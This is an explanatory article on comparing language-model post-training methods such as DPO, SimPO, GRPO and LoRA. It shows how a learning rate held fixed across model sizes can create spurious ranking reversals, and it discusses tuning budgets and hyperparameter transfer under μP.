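# Hyperparameters held fixed across model sizes and spurious reversals in post-training comparisons

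## Post-training methods and the settings they share

Post-training follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Post-training turns that model into one that answers questions, follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. Researchers want to know which of several post-training methods is best and whether the answer depends on the size of the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports that it does. On a test of school mathematics, SimPO scored 10 points below DPO, an older related method, at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion. Both methods ran at both sizes with the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶.

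A reversal is a change in which of two methods scores higher as model size changes. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, or setting, which means that the researcher chooses it before a training run and the run does not learn it. Suppose that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ happens to suit DPO at the small size and SimPO at the large one. The ranking would then reverse even if one method scores higher at both sizes when each has its own best learning rate, and the reversal would be spurious. If the reversal remains after researchers tune each method at each size, it is a genuine scale effect. Telling which one a study has found requires knowing what the methods compute and how the settings affect them.

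### The methods

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches format and basic instruction-following; preference fine-tuning, which fits the style of answers to human taste; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for fields where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. All three adjust the weights $\theta$ of a model that assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to an answer $y$ given a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a model is usually called a "policy".

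Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each example. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes every method's update as a coefficient times the gradient of each token's log-probability. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so every token counts equally, however good or bad the example is. The other methods differ mostly in the coefficient they use.

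Reinforcement learning starts from a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that rates an answer. The reward can come from a checking program or from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between two answers. Maximizing the reward alone tends to wreck the model, because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting:

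$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy produces, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

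Policy-gradient methods optimize this objective by trial and error. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a value model estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, but it clips the ratio of new to old probability to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move far based on one batch. It also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. PPO needs a lot of memory because, as Wang and colleagues note, it keeps four models loaded (policy, reference, reward and value).

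*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where its coefficient is again named $\beta$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that the penalized objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels, and the result is an ordinary loss over a fixed dataset of pairs:

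$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss, averaged over all pairs, falls as the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected answer's. The update depends most on pairs the model still orders wrongly and very little on pairs it already separates well.

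SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, drops the reference model too. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had noticed a mismatch. A model writes text according to its own probabilities, whereas DPO trains a ratio of probabilities, and after DPO training the preferred answer was the more likely one (per token) in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss works on the per-token average directly:

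$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the preferred answer should win. The symbol $\beta$ also appears in DPO, but it has a different role here. The formula has no reference model, so $\beta$ doesn't control how close the policy stays to one. It scales a difference of per-token averages, whereas in DPO it scales a difference of sums over whole answers. The useful values therefore differ widely. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, and for DPO they searched 0.01 to 0.1.

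### What each setting does

Each step of a training run computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets that distance. If it is too low, the run ends before the model has learned much, and if it is too high, the run diverges or damages what the model learned in pretraining. Most runs raise the rate from zero over the first steps and lower it later, so papers quote the peak rate. The AI company Thinking Machines says in its guide *LoRA Primer* that the learning rate is usually the most important hyperparameter.

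SimPO's loss does not penalize drift from the starting model, and Meng and colleagues list a small learning rate first among the factors that kept drift low in practice. They also found that the best learning rate differs between methods. For SimPO, it was 3×10⁻⁷ for one version of Mistral 7B and 10⁻⁶ for one version of Llama 3 8B, although the models are nearly the same size. Those are the lowest and highest of the four values they tried, so the real gap may be wider.

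In DPO, β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. With a lower β, the policy has to move further to reduce the loss by the same amount. The KL coefficient in PPO and GRPO has a similar role, but it is the weight of an explicit penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Li's reinforcement learning runs set it to zero, which removes the penalty. Both are written β, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that some codebases use "beta" for a third quantity, the weight of one term in a combined loss. The line `beta: 0.1` may therefore set different quantities in two configuration files.

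Batch size is the number of examples used for each step. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer steps, since the number of steps is the dataset size times the number of epochs (full passes through the data), divided by the batch size. For 10,000 preference pairs and one epoch, a batch size of 8 gives 1,250 steps and a batch size of 128 gives 78. At the same learning rate, these are very different amounts of training. More epochs add steps but also repeat the examples, which the model may start to memorize. Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice between generating new answers for every step, as *DeepSeekMath* did, and taking several steps on each set of answers.

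### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the first step begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million. Most of the saving is in memory: for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the requirement during training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Researchers with a few graphics processors (GPUs) therefore often use full fine-tuning for small models and LoRA for large ones.

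According to Thinking Machines, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and people often keep the old rate by mistake when they convert their code. Hu and colleagues say that tuning the constant $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, provided the optimizer is Adam and the initialization is scaled suitably. Whether the best learning rate also depends on the rank $r$ varies with the set-up. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that dividing the LoRA update by $r$ makes the best rate nearly independent of rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also finds this under some choices of initialization and scaling, but under others the best rate falls in inverse proportion to rank.

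### Why researchers copy settings across sizes

The proper alternative to copying settings is to tune them for each new model and dataset. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) write in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that practitioners typically rediscover learning rate, batch size, epoch count and other settings from scratch each time. This requires a sweep, which is a set of runs that differ only in one or more settings. The number of runs grows quickly. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates in each of their scenarios, which makes at least 24 combinations per method. Li compared twenty variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. Testing them all on that grid would take at least 480 runs, before any repetition to measure noise, while Li's entire study had about 240. Li used each variant's published defaults instead, partly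 to avoid this "combinatorial explosion".

Cost is a better excuse for not tuning large models than small ones. Li puts the whole study at about $705 of computing, so 480 more runs at the same average price would have cost around $1,400. But the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same grid costs almost fifty times as much at 70 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion. Researchers may therefore tune only at the small size, or not at all, and reuse the settings for larger models. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* offers a way to find the learning rate in cheap LoRA runs and reuse it for full fine-tuning, and gives the expense of tuning as the reason.

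Published recipes supply the hyperparameter values that are carried across model sizes. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath* used 10⁻⁶ for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a batch size of 1,024. Li's runs use the same learning rate and a β of 0.1, but with a batch size of 8 and models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The learning rate is therefore the same in all three, although batch size and model size differ. Rafailov and colleagues themselves raised β to 0.5 for summarization, but they advertised DPO as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning, which probably helped the defaults spread. A year later, Meng and colleagues wrote that tuning is crucial for all methods of this family, including DPO, and that earlier work may have underestimated this and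 reported weak baselines.

The most defensible reason to share a configuration is that it looks like good experimental practice. Papers that introduce new methods test them on different models, data and code, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing their results. Li therefore fixed the model family, training data, optimizer and learning rate schedule, and varied only the loss function. As a result, differences between codebases can't explain the differences between methods in Li's results.

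### What "controlled" leaves uncontrolled

Holding a setting constant is a fair control only if the setting plays the same role in both methods and its value suits both about equally well. β does not play the same role in DPO and SimPO. A shared value of 0.1 is within the range that Meng and colleagues searched for DPO but is a twentieth of the lowest value they recommend for SimPO. The learning rate plays more or less the same role in both methods, but there is no reason to expect one value to suit both equally well, because the best value differs between methods and even between models of similar size. The distance between the shared value and the best value can therefore vary with both method and model size. That distance can change the scores as much as the loss function does, and the configuration file does not show it.

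A study can instead hold the tuning procedure constant and let the settings differ. Meng and colleagues partly did this. They searched the same four learning rates separately for every method, after preliminary runs in which a batch size of 128 and a single epoch generally worked best for all of them. But they searched two values of β and six of γ for SimPO, and only three values of β for DPO. If they tried every combination with every learning rate, there were 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. SimPO then had more chances at a good score, so some of the difference between the two best scores could be luck.

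## How one fixed setting can reverse a ranking

The cost of a badly suited learning rate depends on how far it lies from the best one and how steeply the score falls in between. A response curve plots a method's score at one model size against a setting. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate. Near its top, the curve for method $m$ at model size $N$ is roughly a parabola:

$$S_m(N,x) = P_m(N) - c_m(N)\,\big(x - x_m^*(N)\big)^2$$

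$P_m(N)$ is the tuned peak, the score at the best setting, and $x_m^*(N)$ is the logarithm of the best learning rate. The curvature $c_m(N)$ is the number of points lost when the rate is ten times too high or too low. The subtracted term is the regret, the score lost by using $x$ instead of the best value. Because the formula squares the distance, a rate a hundred times off loses four times as many points as one ten times off.

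The parabola is a simplification, but it has decent support. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 configurations in each of three scenarios and found that the results near the optimum fit a quadratic surface plus normally distributed noise. That region held 57% of the configurations when they fine-tuned a language classifier and 44% when they pretrained a small language model. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, use the same form for pretraining loss and let the best loss, best learning rate and curvature vary with network width. They use the logarithm of the learning rate because, on the original scale, loss worsens gradually below the best rate and sharply above it. For DPO, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of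 the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, fit quadratic surfaces over the logarithms of the learning rate and β. They also normalize regret to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the difference between the best and worst scores in the grid.

### Two equal methods that appear to trade places

In this invented example, methods A and B have the same tuned peak at each size and a curvature of 6 throughout. They differ only in their best learning rates, which both fall by a factor of ten between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

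| Model size | Method | Best rate | Tuned peak | Score at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | A | 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 60 |
| 1B | B | 10⁻⁴ | 60 | 54 |
| 10B | A | 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 74 |
| 10B | B | 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 80 |

A researcher who trains everything at 10⁻⁵ finds A six points ahead at the small size and B six points ahead at the large one, although neither method is actually better at either size. New random seeds would reproduce this result, because the error isn't random. At a shared rate of 10⁻⁶, A leads by 18 points at the small size and 6 at the large one. At 10⁻⁴, B leads by 6 points at the small size and 18 at the large one.

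### The condition for a flip

Write $d_m = x - x_m^*(N)$ for the distance between the rate used and method $m$'s best rate. The observed gap between the methods is then

$$G(N) = \big[P_A(N) - P_B(N)\big] - \big[c_A(N)\, d_A^2 - c_B(N)\, d_B^2\big]$$

The first bracket is the tuned gap and the second is the difference in regret. The observed ranking reverses between two sizes exactly when $G$ has opposite signs at them. If A has the higher tuned peak at both sizes, a reversal requires A's regret to exceed B's by more than the tuned gap at one size and by less at the other. In the example, A's regret at 10B is 6 points and B's is zero, so A could be 4 points better than B at both sizes when both are tuned and still score below B at 10B.

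With equal curvature $c$, the condition has a simple geometric form:

$$G(N) = \big[P_A - P_B\big] + 2c\,\big(x_B^* - x_A^*\big)\big(\bar{x} - x\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the midpoint between the two best rates on the log scale. If the tuned peaks are equal too, the method whose best rate is closer to the shared one scores higher. In the example, the midpoint falls from 10⁻⁴·⁵ to 10⁻⁵·⁵ as the models grow, so any shared rate between those values reverses the ranking.

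The formula can also estimate how far off a learning rate must be to produce a given gap. In Li's comparison, SimPO scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. If both methods had the same peak score when tuned, the curvature was 6 and the learning rate was optimal for DPO, the whole deficit would require a rate about twenty times too high or too low for SimPO. A steeper curve would require a smaller error.

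The same pattern appears in real measurements. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with LoRA and several of its variants. One variant, PiSSA, starts LoRA's added matrices from the principal components of the original weights. These runs vary the batch size rather than the model size, but changing the batch size also shifts the best learning rate.

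| Batch size | LoRA at 3.6×10⁻⁴ | PiSSA at 3.6×10⁻⁴ | LoRA, tuned rate | PiSSA, tuned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 128 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

At the fixed learning rate, LoRA leads by 3.8 points with the small batch and PiSSA leads by 2.1 with the large one. With tuned rates, PiSSA leads by 0.6 and 0.3 points, which is not much more than the spread between repeated runs. The midpoint between the two methods' best rates rises from about 1.5×10⁻⁴ to 6.3×10⁻⁴, and the fixed rate lies between these values, as the condition requires.

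In the same data, with a batch size of 16, training at a tenth of the best learning rate lowers PiSSA's score by 6.3 points and LoRA's by 8.8, so the invented curvature of 6 is plausible. Training at ten times the best rate lowers them by 12.2 and 18.5 points. Real curves are steeper above the best rate than a parabola allows, and they flatten once a run has failed completely. Comparisons at a single learning rate are also common. Of 64 papers on LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues checked, 46 presented results this way.

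### Different optima, curvature and drift

In the example of A and B, the ranking reverses only because the methods have different optima. Tuning each method at the small size would prevent the reversal. A would use 10⁻⁵ on the large model and B would use 10⁻⁴. Both settings would be ten times too high, so both methods would score 74 and remain tied.

Different curvature can reverse a ranking even if the two methods have the same best rate at each size. Suppose that rate is 10⁻⁵ at the small size and 10⁻⁶ at the large one. With tuned rates, A leads B by 62 to 60 at the small size and by 82 to 80 at the large one. A has a curvature of 6 and B has a curvature of 2. If the rate is fixed at 10⁻⁵, A still leads by 62 to 60 at the small size, but it trails by 76 to 78 at the large one, because the wrong rate lowers A's score by 6 points and B's by only 2.

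Curvature can also change with model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) drew random settings for pretraining runs and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If post-training curves flatten similarly, the same mismatch between the fixed setting and the best one would worsen the small model's result more. In a reversal, the small model's result could then be the misleading one, and it also takes less compute to check.

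Different drift means that one method's best rate moves further than the other's as the model grows. Tuning at the small size does not remove this cause, and it can hide a reversal that is real. Suppose that B overtakes A: the tuned peaks are 60 for A and 57 for B at 1B, then 80 for A and 83 for B at 10B. Both methods have their best rate at 10⁻⁵ at the small size. A's best rate stays there, while B's falls to 10⁻⁶. With a curvature of 6, a researcher who tunes both methods carefully at 1B and reuses the result sees this:

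| Model size | A, tuned | B, tuned | A at 10⁻⁵ | B at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 60 | 57 | 60 | 57 |
| 10B | 80 | 83 | 80 | 77 |

A appears to lead by three points at both sizes, and nothing in the scores at 10⁻⁵ hints that B is better at 10B.

More generally, if method $m$'s best rate moves by $\delta_m$ on the log scale between the small and large models, the penalty for reusing the small model's best rate at the large size is $c_m \delta_m^2$. When curvature is equal, tuning only the small model favors the method whose optimum moves least. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) proves that, under regularity conditions near the optimum, the penalty for reusing a small network's best settings in a very wide one scales with the square of the distance between the two optima.

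Researchers do tune on small models to save computing. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tuned DPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, over four learning rates and six values of β. It tried the two best settings on an 8-billion-parameter model and then used one setting for every final run, up to 14 billion parameters. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO learning rate changes over that range of sizes. In a project that uses only one method, this procedure can at worst lower the score somewhat, but in a comparison of two methods it can favor the worse one.

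### Spurious reversals and genuine scale effects

A reversal observed at a shared setting is genuine if the tuned gap $P_A(N) - P_B(N)$ changes sign between the two sizes, and spurious if it does not. Any change in the tuned gap between sizes is a genuine scale effect, whether or not the ranking reverses. These definitions apply to the underlying scores. Measured peaks contain noise, so a change of sign in the measured gap counts only if the gap changes by more than noise could produce.

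A method's advantage can shrink as models grow, without the ranking reversing, even when each method is tuned separately. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) separately tuned eleven optimizers for pretraining. The fastest ones trained about 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The 1.1 figure is slightly less certain because they extrapolated the best settings for the largest model from smaller ones.

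The same results can also reflect both a real effect of scale and a distortion from the shared learning rate. Suppose that, with both methods tuned, A leads B by 4 points at the small size and 1 point at the large size. Suppose also that the shared rate lowers A's score by 3 points more than B's, but only at the large size. A would then appear to lead by 4 points at the small size and trail by 2 at the large size. The reversal is spurious because A still leads at both sizes when tuned, but half of the six-point change is a real effect of scale.

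### Which settings have to be tuned

To find a tuned peak, researchers must first choose which settings to tune. In *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) classify hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the researcher must optimize for each value of the scientific ones to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold at other values.

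When a study compares post-training methods across model sizes, the method and the model size are scientific hyperparameters, and the learning rate is normally a nuisance hyperparameter. Using the same learning rate for every method and size makes it a fixed hyperparameter. That is legitimate, but it narrows the conclusion. Li's reversal is evidence about DPO and SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and a claim about the methods in general needs more evidence.

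Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a web edition of the playbook's advice, explains when fixing a setting is acceptable. Fixing a setting does more damage the more its best value depends on the scientific hyperparameters. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights a little at each step. Its best value typically depends on model size, so comparing sizes at a single weight decay wouldn't be very informative. Settings with the same name can also need different ranges, as β does in DPO and SimPO. According to Google, the learning rates that work well for the optimizers Adam and Nesterov momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude. On a limited budget, though, a researcher who tunes everything may tune each setting too poorly to compare the methods fairly.

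Fixing one nuisance setting also changes the result of a sweep over another. Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances from the joint optimum in log learning rate and log β, with regret $c_u u^2 + 2huv + c_v v^2$. A researcher who holds β at distance $v$ and tunes only the learning rate will settle on $u = -hv/c_u$, which leaves a regret of $(c_v - h^2/c_u)\,v^2$. The sweep can therefore show a clean peak in the middle of its range that is still lower than the peak from tuning both settings, by an amount that differs between methods.

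The range of the hyperparameter search can also change a ranking. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier with Adam and with simpler optimizers. When they tuned the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, Adam did worse. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's update, all the optimizers performed about equally well. The confidence intervals did not reveal this dependence because they measure only noise between runs. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) also reports that whether Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum is the better choice depends on the learning rate.

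"Tuned" always means tuned over a stated set of values. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) recommends defining each algorithm under comparison to include its tuning procedure and search range.

### When the better method is harder to tune

A method that performs better when fully tuned can still be the worse choice, because tuning is always limited. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical optimizers. One has the better optimum, but only within a very narrow range of hyperparameter settings. The other performs well over most of the range and is likely to give the better result when the researcher can run only a few trials.

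Suppose a researcher tries learning rates at equal intervals of $s$ on the log scale, and the optimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between two of them. The squared distance to the nearest rate is then $s^2/12$ on average, so the expected best score under the response curve is $P - c s^2/12$. Suppose also that A has a tuned peak of $P = 82$ and a curvature of $c = 40$, while B has a peak of 80 and a curvature of 6. With rates ten times apart ($s=1$), the expected best score is 78.7 for A and 79.5 for B. Halving the interval raises these scores to 81.2 and 79.9, which puts A ahead.

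Suppose A's curvature falls to 6 at a larger size while its tuned lead stays at 2 points. The coarse grid then shows B ahead at the small size and A ahead at the large one. This reversal is spurious by the definition above, since A has the higher tuned peak at both sizes. But B is still the better choice at the small size for anyone who can run only the coarse grid.

A claim that a ranking reverses with model size should state the tuning budget and the search range. Teja S and colleagues draw $k$ results at random from a large library of finished runs, keep the best, and average that best result over many repeated draws. If the gap between two methods on this measure changes sign with model size, the reversal is genuine at a budget of $k$ runs, even if it would disappear with more.

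A comparison from pretraining comes close to this kind of reversal. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain normalization layers that rescale their internal signals. Placing these layers after each block's addition step ("post-norm") makes a model harder to tune than placing them before the block's computation ("pre-norm"). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried four times as many configurations for post-norm as for pre-norm at the two smaller of three sizes, and post-norm was still more sensitive to its settings. One of their extrapolations puts post-norm ahead at sizes larger than they tested, while another keeps pre-norm ahead. They recommend pre-norm, partly because, they argue, an architecture that is better in theory is worse in practice if researchers can't find good settings for it.

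## Why the best settings move with model size

How much a shared setting distorts a comparison depends on how far each method's best value shifts as models grow. Most theory about these shifts concerns pretraining, where the weights start random and the data rarely repeat. Post-training is short and starts from pretrained weights, so pretraining results only partly carry over. The LoRA rules, the DPO gradient and the KL formula below apply directly to post-training.

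### Learning rate and curvature

For a loss with one weight, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, the gradient is $\lambda w$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. At $\eta = 1/\lambda$ the step lands exactly on the minimum, so the best learning rate gets smaller as the curvature increases. Above $\eta = 2/\lambda$ each step overshoots by more than the last and the run diverges.

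The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction and is measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. One learning rate applies to all directions, so the largest eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, limits how high that rate can be. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez et al., 2024) compares image classifiers of different widths. When the networks were scaled with μP, a method explained below, the sharpness followed almost the same path at every width and the best learning rate stayed the same. Under another scaling method, the sharpness fell as the networks got wider and the best learning rate changed. This is a correlation, but it held across several architectures.

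The sharpness also tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there. The learning rate therefore partly determines the sharpness, so measuring the sharpness at the start isn't enough to find the best rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the relevant sharpness is that of the rescaled loss. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) derives a ceiling for this sharpness of $(2/\eta - \gamma)(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, where $\gamma$ is here the weight decay and $\beta_1$ is Adam's momentum constant. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the factor $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$ is 19.

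Kalra and colleagues also tracked a version of curvature that takes less compute to measure, using the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and through the next stage. They had expected the rise because the ceiling on curvature goes up as the learning rate decays. A released checkpoint's curvature therefore probably reflects its training length and schedule as well as its size. If the 1B and 7B models of a family had different schedules, their best post-training learning rates could differ for reasons unrelated to parameter count.

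The best learning rate also depends on the benchmark. When the same researchers trained the pretrained 7B model for another billion tokens on mixtures of mathematics and pretraining text, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) were typically best at high learning rates and with little pretraining text. Scores on MMLU (general knowledge) held up best at low rates, which kept the model's pretraining loss low. A shared rate can therefore be nearly right for one test and wrong for another. The experiment used a single model size, so it can't show whether the trade-off shifts with scale.

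### Maximal update parametrization

The clearest prediction about size is that Adam's learning rate $\eta$ should fall as $1/n$ as layer width $n$ grows. A hidden unit computes $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$ over $n$ inputs. At initialization the weights are random, with variance $1/n$, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum stays moderate at any width. But Adam then moves each weight by roughly $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the sign of $x_j$, so all $n$ changes push the sum the same way and it moves by about $\eta n$. Scaling $\eta$ as $1/n$ keeps this movement about the same size in wide and narrow layers.

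Maximal update parametrization (μP) turns this reasoning into rules for every part of a network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived the version for Adam in *Tensor Programs V*. Hidden and output weights get a learning rate proportional to $1/n$. The embedding layer keeps a constant rate because it looks up one vector per token and doesn't sum over the width. The output layer also starts from smaller weights, and attention scores use a different scaling. Under these rules, a base learning rate tuned on a narrow network should be close to the best one for a wide network.

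At fixed depth, a model four times as wide has about sixteen times as many hidden weights, and the best learning rate for those weights is a quarter as large. This is a shift of 0.6 on a base-10 log scale. With the curvature of 6 from the invented examples, keeping the small model's learning rate would lower the large model's score by about 2.2 points.

Under the standard parametrization, the default in most software, the best learning rate changes with model width. In *Tensor Programs V*, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten for a simple image classifier as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. For a translation model, settings tuned at a quarter of the width made the full model diverge. Under μP, transferring settings from the narrower model gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 when the same compute was used to tune the full model directly. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM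 Architectures* (2026) reports a smaller shift in language models. The best rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as width grew, and reusing the narrow model's rate made results 1.1% to 8.7% worse, depending on the architecture.

Lowering a single global learning rate as width grows does not reproduce μP, because the hidden layers learn at a suitable speed but the embeddings hardly learn at all. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all sixteen combinations of the four differences between the two parametrizations and found that the embedding layer's rate accounts for nearly all of μP's advantage under AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. When the learning rate is swept separately for each part of a network, the best values also follow different trends. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best rate for the router, which assigns tokens to specialized subnetworks,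 fell steadily from 7.6×10⁻⁴ at 500 million parameters to 4.9×10⁻⁴ at 4 billion, while the best rate for the embeddings went up and down without a clear trend.

### Why fine-tuned checkpoints don't inherit the transfer

μP scales both the initial weights and the learning rate for each type of layer with model width. An ordinary fine-tuning script applies one learning rate to every layer, which discards the layer-by-layer scaling even if the model's developers used μP in pretraining. A researcher who downloads a 1.5B and a 7B checkpoint and trains both at 10⁻⁶ is therefore not using μP.

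Adding the scaling back would not guarantee transfer. The derivation starts from random weights, and the conference version of *Tensor Programs V* describes the method as "generally not applicable to the finetuning of pretrained models". The paper's reason is that the right amount of regularization, meaning whatever keeps a model from overfitting, depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model, while μP's rules depend only on the model. This is a problem when fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, though mostly not when pretraining on abundant text.

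The argument about adding up $n$ changes still partly applies, because Adam's updates accumulate in the same way whether the starting weights are random or pretrained. It gives a reason to expect lower optimal learning rates in wider models during full fine-tuning, but it doesn't determine the constant factor, which can differ between checkpoints.

Three further gaps matter for comparisons across sizes:

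- **Depth.** Model families usually get deeper as well as wider. *Tensor Programs V* supports transfer across depth only by experiment, and only for pre-norm transformers. An extension called Depth-μP adds a theory for depth, but Noci and colleagues found that the rate did not transfer when each residual block contained several layers, as transformer blocks do. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reports that settings for another optimizer, Scion, carried over when width and depth both grew fourfold, and calls this evidence preliminary.
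- **Training length.** The experiments in *Tensor Programs V* suggest a minimum of about 5,000 steps for reliable transfer. A DPO run can have fewer than 100.
- **New data.** The same paper warns that settings may not transfer to different data or tasks, and post-training changes both.

Kalra and Barkeshli add that μP's assumptions do not hold in ordinary pretraining either. The theory takes width to infinity with the number of steps and the dataset fixed, but real runs have many more steps than units of width and usually use more data for larger models. Transfer works better in practice than the derivation explains, which is a reason for caution about extending it to post-training by analogy.

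### Extrapolating from smaller runs

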